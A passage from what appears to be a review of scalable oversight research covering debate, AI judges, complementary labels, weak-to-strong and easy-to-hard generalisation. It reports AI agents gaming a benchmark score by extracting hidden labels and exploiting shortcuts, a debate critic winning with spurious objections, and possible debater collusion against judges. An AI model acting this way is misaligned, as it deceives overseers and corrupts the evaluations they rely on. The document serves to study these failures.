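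Other teams reported mixed results in 2026. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. They suspect that the starting model had already nearly mastered the problems. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* selects the best-scoring of several attempts instead of training the model. Choosing from ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40%. Adding a critic helped, but optimising the critic as well added little, so the benefit may come mostly from having a critique at all.

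Whether debate helps also depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge, only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These experiments used mathematics, code and logic, where a flaw is usually clear once someone points it out. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested debate on research that might contain deliberate sabotage, which is closer to the tasks developers worry about, and found little or no benefit over a lone judge.

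### Biases of AI judges

Replacing human judges with a model replaces their biases with the model's. Bob's long critiques exploited one such bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reported another: models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with this bias would train a policy to resemble the judge, even where a different approach was better.

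The bias is a particular problem in scalable oversight, where an older model often judges its successor. The two models may have learned from much of the same text and make the same mistakes, so the judge would probably accept the successor's errors. Another company's model might catch more of them, but it can still share some errors if it was trained on similar data.

Kenton and colleagues also tried training the critic with the correct answers. It learned to persuade the judge of the truth, but slowly, and they suggest that the judge was too noisy and too hard to persuade. So a true critique doesn't guarantee a better label. Developers can test a judge for known biases with rewritten answers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for reward models, but unknown biases are harder to find. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent,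 unless something in the training process counteracts this.

### Dividing the task into parts

Decomposition divides an evaluation into questions that people can answer. For the report, one person could check that the figures match the data, another that the code runs the analysis the text describes, and a third that the statistical test suits the experiment. An AI assistant can propose the questions and draft the answers. People still have to decide whether each answer is right, whether the questions leave anything out, and what the answers together imply about the report.

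When an evaluation is split into parts, the result depends on whether the parts cover everything that matters and whether people can put them back together. Small errors also add up. If a verdict needs 20 independent answers and people get each one right 95% of the time, they get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Yudelson and colleagues tried a version of decomposition on the sabotage problem, with parallel AI agents each investigating one specific kind of sabotage. The agents beat a single judge by about 0.09 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. The gain was within the noise, so it justifies a larger test but is not evidence that the method works.

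Dividing a task doesn't remove the judgement calls in it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an automated search for bad behaviour in a model, a seemingly well-defined task that still requires somebody to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the results. Experts can disagree about all of these, as the AI safety researchers did when they judged research proposals. Even if nine of an evaluation's ten parts are easy to check, the verdict may depend entirely on the tenth, such as a judgement about whether an artificial test resembles real use. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error.

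### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some tasks are hard to judge because they span several fields and nobody knows every field involved. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but certain that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements, called complementary labels.

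Each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. The evaluator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives the evaluator the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

Call the model's accuracy A, and let r be the rate at which it picks the option that the specialist ruled out. The model picks a wrong option with probability 1 − A. Because the specialist was a random choice, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, so a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). Hence r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

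A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

With four options and a rate of 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. The formula holds even if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the others, because the choice of specialist does not depend on which answers the model tends to give.

To match the precision of ordinary labels, an evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. This is 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

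In Yin and colleagues' experiments on medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. The typical standard deviation was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. But on a small set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, complementary labels gave an estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Combining the two kinds of label was usually more precise than using either alone.

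Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists will sometimes miss a case that belongs to their field, and the estimate is sensitive to these errors. If there are four options, the model is right 90% of the time, and each specialist overlooks one in ten of their own cases, the estimate is about 82%. It is too low because the method counts a correct answer as a mistake whenever the specialist has wrongly ruled it out.

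The labels can also guide training in a broad sense. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidate workflows (arrangements of prompts and model calls) in an automated search that changed the workflow but not the model's weights. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried two scoring formulas and reported the better result for each benchmark. The labels would be a much weaker signal for rewarding single answers, because each label rules out only one of the three wrong answers to a four-option question.

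The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, which a research report doesn't have. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can be framed as a choice from such a list. For instance, when a large online service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether oversight can keep up

These experiments involve modest gaps in ability, and researchers disagree about whether any such method can work on a model far more capable than its judges. In August 2026, Irving debated the question for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long disputed that current methods can make advanced AI safe. Irving had by then left the AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected aligning superhuman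 AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving develops his side of the argument most fully in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), written with Hilton, Buhl and Pfau. They argue that debate can produce a training signal that rewards the intended behaviour if three further conditions hold: training explores widely enough to find the strong arguments, researchers solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human judgements that debate relies on are good. The strongest point in favour of debate is that the judge never has to be as capable as the debaters. A model as capable as the one that wrote the output searches for the arguments, and people only have to be right about the small claims at the end. The conditions are also separate problems that researchers can work on before models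 become superhuman.

The best argument for Yudkowsky's pessimism is that debate training rewards whoever persuades the judge, whether by being right or by exploiting a weakness in the judge. The DeepMind researchers noticed Bob's tricks because they had the correct answers and could see accuracy collapse. Without an answer key, they would have seen only a critic that won its debates. An auditor can easily spot capital letters, but a far more capable model might find a weakness in human judgement that no auditor would recognise. The two debaters could also cooperate against the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that already misaligned models could easily collude. They propose starting debate training earlier, before models are inclined to collude, and rewarding each player for defeating the other.

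Much therefore depends on whether developers can begin with a trustworthy model and keep it trustworthy as it improves. The DeepMind results partly support Irving, because a critic did protect a weaker judge through long training, but they also partly support Yudkowsky, because the critic found an exploit of its own almost immediately and the fix came from people who could check the answers. Although Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky about how difficult the problem is, he isn't relaxed about the risks. When 80,000 Hours asked him when it would be right to slow down AI development, he replied "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably show that the right time had already passed.

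## Training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor

Scalable oversight aims to correct a supervisor's labels before training. A developer can instead train a stronger model on the uncorrected labels and hope that it outperforms its supervisor. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this regularly happens when a small language model labels data for a larger one, and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers have since worked out conditions under which the stronger model must outperform its supervisor, and have looked for training methods that increase its advantage.

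### Why a student can beat its teacher

Training rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited labels, the student would eventually match them all and perform no better than the teacher, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. In practice, training stops well before that, and what the student learns first depends on what it already represents.

A large pretrained model represents many of the distinctions that developers care about. If it can write complicated programs, for example, its activations probably carry information about whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to pick out this distinction from everything else the model represents, rather than teach it from scratch, and labels with many mistakes can do that.

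Suppose a small model labels 1,000 film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 200 wrong because it handles sarcasm and double negatives erratically. A larger model that can already tell praise from criticism can match the 800 correct labels from that distinction alone. It would have to learn the other 200 almost one by one, so it will tend to learn the correct rule first. But if the small model's mistakes came from marking every long review as favourable, the larger model could also learn that simple rule.

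Burns and colleagues found signs that weak labels bring out the right distinction. On a selection of language tasks, they fitted linear classifiers to a large model's final activations, using correct labels, and these averaged 72% accuracy. When they first trained the whole model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. For the largest students, putting five weakly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as ordinary training on weak labels, which suggests the labels mainly indicate what the task is.

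The student learns the teacher's mistakes later in training. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The gain varied widely between tasks. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. They tested three kinds of task: 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

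| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most effective change |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 with the weakest teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to more than 0.4 when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the answers themselves |

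The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. It counteracts the usual term, which penalises the student for departing from the weak label. Suppose the label is "false" but the student gives "true" a probability of 80%. The usual term pulls the student towards "false", the extra term pushes it further towards "true", and if the extra term has enough weight, the student keeps its answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer of its teacher's mistakes. The method depends on the student's own predictions being mostly right. It slightly worsened the results of smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm.

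For chess, a chain of models worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, so that no student was much stronger than its teacher. This brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The chess results also show a weakness in PGR. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR may not reflect this because it compares the trained student with its teacher and does not account for the student's performance before training.

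Reward modelling is the task closest to practice, and it was where students gained least. Training the student first on the text of the conversations and answers, without the human preference labels, raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They did not train a policy against the models, so their results don't show whether a policy would exploit the remaining errors. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

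### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must beat its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their result covers models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

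The proof needs only a little algebra. Write g for the truth, w for the weak teacher's prediction, s for the student's, and E for the average over all inputs. Then

E(w − g)² = E(s − g)² + E(w − s)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − g)].

The left side is the teacher's error, and the first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, a small step from s towards g would bring the student closer to the teacher. But training has already made the student as close to the teacher as it can get, so the last term cannot be negative.

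This argument uses three assumptions:

- Training has found the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. A student that disagreed with its teacher because of a bug would gain nothing from it.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This is true if developers freeze most of the network and train only its last linear layer.
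- The truth is in that set, a condition called realisability. Otherwise, part of the disagreement may be the student's own mistake.

Systematic errors in the labels can leave the inequality true but useless. For a student with a trainable linear layer, the teacher's error splits into a part that the student can express, which it copies in full, and a part that it cannot, which it drops. In the example above, these are 0.12 and 0.08. If the teacher always overrates long answers and the student represents length, the student can express the whole error. It then reproduces the teacher exactly, so the misfit is 0 and the inequality guarantees only that the student's error is no more than 0.20. Human blind spots may well be systematic errors that the student can express.

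Charikar and colleagues tested the result on three sets of molecular data, and the gain closely followed the misfit. On one set, about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained students from eight weak teachers of different sizes. To pick the best student, they chose the one with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit, 0.897, and it also had the lowest true error, 1.071. However, all eight students had a true error above the calculated value, so the strict guarantee failed, as it can when the student cannot fully represent the truth or sees too few labels. A developer would need some correct labels to estimate the teacher's error, but could measure the misfit without them.

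### Extensions beyond squared error

Language models are usually trained on cross-entropy, which scores predicted probabilities, and two 2025 papers extend the inequality to this case. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves it for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also extends it to KL divergence and keeps the convexity assumption.

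KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the teacher gives "true" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 with the teacher first and 1.61 with the student first. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's guarantee requires the student first, so it doesn't cover ordinary training, which puts the teacher first. The guarantee also requires convexity, which classifiers tend to violate. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by averaging the outputs of many final layers, which leaves an error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows. In their experiments, 100 layers were enough for the misfit to predict the gain well.

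Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and realisability. They average over the randomness in how the teacher and student were trained, and obtain

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε,

with an explicit formula for ε. Many different teachers could have led to the same student, and ε vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of those teachers. In one worked example, a sufficiently large student reaches this point, which helps explain why size matters. Their analysis also favours students that make confident predictions, in line with the success of the confidence loss. But the formula for ε includes the student's distance from the truth, so a developer without correct labels cannot calculate it. The theory explains why students often win without certifying that a particular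 student has.

### Training only on the more reliable labels

One way to keep the student from copying its teacher's mistakes is to remove incorrect labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate how likely each weak label is to be correct. They run the teacher on questions with known answers, record its activations at the end of each response, and train the network to predict from those activations whether the answer was right. They then use the network to score the teacher's answers to new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring ones.

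For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. The table gives average accuracy for the largest student in each of two model families.

| | OLMo2-13B student | Qwen3-14B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
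| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

PGR would be a poor guide here because the OLMo2 student starts so far above its teacher. Its PGR is 0.81 before any training and 0.83 after training on randomly chosen weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. On that measure, random weak labels gave the student only 12% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and trusted labels gave 96%.

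In mathematics, the trust function learned from one set of problems and then selected answers to a harder set. Students recovered 89–92% of the improvement, although only 69% of the selected answers were right with one of the weaker teachers. In chess, the Qwen3-14B student solved 44.1% of test puzzles, against 39.9% for a student trained on correct solutions to the same number of puzzles. The filter's choice of puzzles explains most of this difference. When the researchers kept the chosen puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%. The score of the student trained on correct labels is therefore not an upper limit, since a student trained on a better selection of puzzles can do better. Results for the OLMo2 family were weaker, with the largest student recovering 76%.

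Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain for chess, in which each student became the next teacher, and the final model reached 48.2%. The main limitation is that the method needs correct labels on a similar task. Trust functions worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so one trained on checkable tasks might fail on research reports. Trust functions also use the teacher's activations, which a developer doesn't have if the teacher is a person.

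Agreement between several supervisors can also serve as a filter. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied this to biological reasoning. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a type of liver cell changes the activity of another. Experiments supply the final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through an invented mechanism, so the researchers wanted a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. They had to train it without expert labels because paying biologists to check millions of steps would cost too much.

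They generated 351,000 chains of reasoning and collected several weak labels for each step. Some came from a language model that judged the step several times, with different background information each time. Others came from letting a model continue from the step several times and checking how often it reached the right final answer. They took the majority vote as the label and estimated its reliability in two ways: by how much the weak labels for that step agreed, and by how much they agreed for each of the 20 most similar steps about biologically similar genes. The second measure draws on a theory that a student model can correct an isolated labelling mistake if similar examples have correct labels.

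The two measures sort the steps into four groups. Chan and colleagues choose chains of reasoning so that the four groups are about equally common, rather than keeping only the group where both measures are high, because its steps are often trivial. They can then exclude any group's labels from training. They report competitive performance with fewer labelled steps. But the supervisors can still share a mistake because they all relied on the correct final answer. A plausible false step that often leads to that answer could pass both checks.

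### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A developer with several possible supervisors might simply pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be a mistake. They study squared error and a student that learns linearly, and build on the point that such a student copies only the errors it can express. Its own error is then

student's error = floor + inherited error,

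where the floor is the error it would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a supervisor whose error has components of 4 and 1 and a student with a floor of 2. If the student can express only the smaller component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3 and it beats its supervisor. If it can express only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6 and it does worse than the labels it learned from.

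More unlabelled data is not always enough to determine whether training on a weaker supervisor's labels will help. Li and Cai construct two possible versions of the truth in which the supervisors give identical labels and produce identical students. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one version and increases it by 1 in the other. Without correct labels, any procedure for predicting whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two versions.

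A modest number of correct labels can resolve this. For m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected loss from combining the supervisors imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however large the student's representation. Going from 100 to 400 correct labels therefore cuts that limit to a quarter. But the labels must come from the same mix of questions that the student will face, and a small sample may contain none of the rare cases where a supervisor fails. For tasks that people cannot evaluate, even a small representative sample may be impossible to obtain. Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how often the most accurate supervisor is the wrong choice for a real language model.

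### Transferring what training changed in a small model

The way a weaker model changed during training can also be useful. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that this can make a student worse if it starts out better than its teacher. Their 7-billion-parameter student initially scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. After copying a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%, it fell to about 50%.

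The small teacher had improved a great deal through reinforcement learning, from 28.5% to 51.3%, and the researchers wanted to pass on this improvement without the small model's limitations. They compared the teacher with its own earlier version. For a prompt x and an answer y, the shift is

Δ(y | x) = log P_after(y | x) − log P_before(y | x).

The shift for a token is ln 2, or about 0.69, if reinforcement learning doubled the teacher's probability of producing it, and about −0.69 if it halved that probability. Feng and colleagues used this shift as the student's reward and penalised the student for moving too far from its starting point. Under standard assumptions, the shift equals the reward that trained the teacher, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each prompt. With this method, the same student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter student that was already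 far ahead of the teacher rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

The small model learned from verifiable rewards, so the original signal was sound. If it had learned from human judges who mistakenly preferred confident wrong answers, the shift would presumably carry that preference to the larger model. The method makes a reward easier to reuse but cannot correct the reward's errors.

The transferred reward also stopped being a reliable guide to mathematical accuracy when training optimised it too strongly. It is not very informative on text that neither version of the teacher would be likely to write. In a test with another student, training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved the model further in the teacher's direction than a limit of 2,000 did, but accuracy was lower, at 45.6% against 48.8%.

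### Nine agents look for a better method

Research on weak-to-strong training is easy to automate, because experiments take little compute and each can be scored by its PGR. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported an experiment in which nine agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked on the problem. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The training data and part of the test data came from the HelpSteer collections, and the rest of the test data came from the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The researchers set aside datasets on checking mathematics and code for later use.

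Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, ran its own experiments and shared its findings on a forum. The researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that they still achieved almost three times the human score.

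Many of the successful methods used the student's own judgement to decide which weak labels to believe. One, which scored 0.93, gave more weight to labels that agreed with a probe fitted to the student's activations without any labels. Another, which scored 0.78, treated each label as uncertain evidence. Suppose the untrained student gives response A an 80% chance of being the preferred one, but the teacher chooses B, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is correct is

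(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%.

The student then trains on a label that favours A, and the method repeats the calculation with the improved student. If the student had started at 52%, the same calculation would give A only a 42% chance, and the label would still favour the teacher's choice. The method can therefore correct the teacher only where the student already has a clear and mostly accurate preference.

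The researchers tried two methods on mathematics and code, changing the methods' settings but not their design. Both transferred better to mathematics than to code. The better method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was still twice the human baseline. The other achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate there.

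Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This is still the only test at production scale. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect that a better way of drawing out those preferences would help. They tried only one method, so the trial provides little evidence about the others.

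### What the agents' cheating reveals about PGR

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. They used the shortcuts in the mathematics and code datasets, and changed one answer at a time to reveal its hidden label. Some agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them to find out which worked, without needing the teacher's labels or the student's judgement. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting how often agents could check their scores helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

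Another exploit is harder to separate from normal research. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the version with the highest score, and used it to train the next generation. Human researchers do the same thing less efficiently when they try many variants and report the best. If chance variation gives a method's measured PGR a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.13 above the average even if the method is no better, and that advantage will disappear on new data.

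The score of 0.97 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The results on mathematics and code are more informative, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. Even on those tasks, a high PGR shows only that a method worked for a particular pair of models and kind of data, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend developing methods on several domains at once.

PGR can only be measured on tasks with an answer key, so Anthropic hopes to use such tasks to find a method general enough to train automated researchers to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. A developer would then have to trust the method without knowing its PGR on those questions, although the best method so far scored only half as high on code as on mathematics.

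## Training on easy tasks and relying on transfer to hard ones

A model that learns from a weaker supervisor has to overcome the supervisor's mistakes. Developers can avoid this problem by collecting labels only for tasks that people judge reliably, in the hope that the training also improves the model on tasks that people cannot judge. Researchers call such transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

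A developer can train the policy on easy problems and rely on its problem-solving skill to transfer to hard ones. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model to judge solutions to easy problems and rely on that skill to transfer when it scores solutions to hard ones. The second approach allows the policy to keep training on hard problems that have no answer key, but if the reward model misjudges solutions to those problems, the policy learns from incorrect scores.

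### Easy questions as training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well learning from easy examples transfers to hard questions. They took questions from four collections, ranging from third-grade science to college physics, and divided them into easy and hard by human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They gave language models correctly answered examples, either easy or hard, and tested the models on hard questions. The main results come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with at most ten examples in its prompt.

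Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions. A score of 100% means training on easy examples worked as well as training on hard ones. Unlike PGR, SGR excludes what the model could already do before training.

Training on easy examples recovered 70–100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. Easy examples can be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and people mislabel them more often. When Hase and colleagues made the hard labels wrong twice as often as the easy ones, training on easy labels gave better results on college questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

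The gap was sometimes tiny, however. On the college questions, easy and hard examples gave results within 0.4 percentage points of each other at all three model sizes, yet SGR ranged from 75% to 109%. At an SGR of 75%, easy examples fall short by a quarter of the gap. If that quarter was 0.4 points, even hard examples improved accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Hase and colleagues say they were trying to draw out knowledge the models already had from pretraining. Their result is encouraging for a developer whose model already has the necessary ability, but weak evidence about abilities the model would still have to acquire.

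Transfer also weakened as the training questions became easier. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty from how models perform on it, and sorts questions from six benchmarks into ten levels. It reports that training helped less as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

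These findings may be compatible, because the questions that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. On school science questions, Hase and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.14 between their model-based measure of difficulty and any human measure. Questions that are easy for people therefore probably include many that are hard for models, which would make the difficulty gap between training and test questions smaller for models than human ratings suggest. Both kinds of difficulty matter to developers, because human difficulty determines which tasks have reliable labels, while difficulty for the model may determine how well training on those tasks transfers to harder ones.

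The tasks a model is used for can differ from its training tasks in form as well as difficulty. Reviewing a research report, for example, differs from answering exam questions in both ways. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems improved performance on larger ones of the same kind with every method except plain fine-tuning. Transfer was harder when the same procedure appeared in a different form.

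### Transferring the evaluator

If judging a solution is easier than producing one, the skill of judging may also transfer further. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They gave their models worked solutions for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

Sun and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether each step of a solution was correct and, in one version, whether the final answer was too. They first used these models to choose between many solutions that the policy wrote to the same problem. Each solution's score became its weight in a vote on the answer. Suppose six solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. A simple majority vote picks 12. But if the reward model scores the first six at 0.2 each and the other four at 0.5 each, the totals are 1.2 and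 2.0, so the weighted vote picks 15.

With a 34-billion-parameter policy, weighted voting over 1,024 solutions reached 52.5% on a test covering all five difficulty levels, while majority voting over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. Weighted voting also did better when both methods used the same number of solutions, by a larger margin on harder problems. Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer from easy to hard problems better than policies do.

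They found a similar benefit in programming, using a reward model trained only on introductory problems. When the reward model chose the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems that the policy fully solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition-level problems, the number fully solved rose from none to three out of 100.

The evidence is weaker for using the transferred reward model as a training signal. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies by reinforcement learning, starting from two sets of worked solutions. The table gives the policies' accuracy before training and after the most successful training method.

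| Worked solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

The study's headline figure for this method, 34.0%, is an average over all levels. The overall scores imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the improvements on levels 4 and 5 amount to roughly seven and three extra problems solved. Much of that improvement did not depend on the transferred reward model. Policies trained only on easy problems, with the known answers as the reward, reached 14.1% and 15.3%, within about two problems of the best results.

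With one training method, accuracy on hard problems reached 16.0% when Sun and colleagues used only easy questions. It fell to 10.7%, below the policy's starting accuracy, when they added hard questions for which the reward model was the only source of reward. They also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels. A developer without answers to hard problems could not do this, and might keep training after the policy starts to get worse.

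A reward model can be good enough to choose between solutions a policy has already written but still be a poor training target, because during training the policy adapts to the reward model's scores.

### Do checkable tasks teach uncheckable ones?

Level 5 problems are hard, but they still have a final answer that a program can check, unlike many of the tasks that worry developers. Several companies train their models heavily on mathematics and code, which have verifiable rewards, so it matters whether that training also improves work that no program can check.

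In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training problems (mathematics or open-ended conversation) separately from the kind of reward. Earlier comparisons had usually changed both together, which made it impossible to tell which mattered. Yin and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm, and rewarded the answers with either a mechanical check or a reward model trained on human preferences.

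| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Mechanical check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The mathematics column shows accuracy on the same 500-problem test that Sun and colleagues used, and the chat column shows the share of comparisons won, as judged by an AI and adjusted for answer length.

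Training on mathematics improved chat, but only up to a point. More checkable questions do not seem to raise that limit. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on chat. Training on chat, without any known answers, improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mechanically checked mathematics did slightly better, but only on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

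Chat training probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its mathematics score to 76.4%, most of the way to its final score, while its chat score kept rising as the number of prompts grew. Yin and colleagues also suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning from human preferences.

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Mixing mathematics and chat prompts under one reward model kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in chat. Training in stages also worked, but the order mattered. Training on mathematics and then chat gave the highest mathematics score among the 4-billion-parameter models (83.2%) and a chat score of 48.8%. When chat came first, the later mathematics training reduced the chat score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

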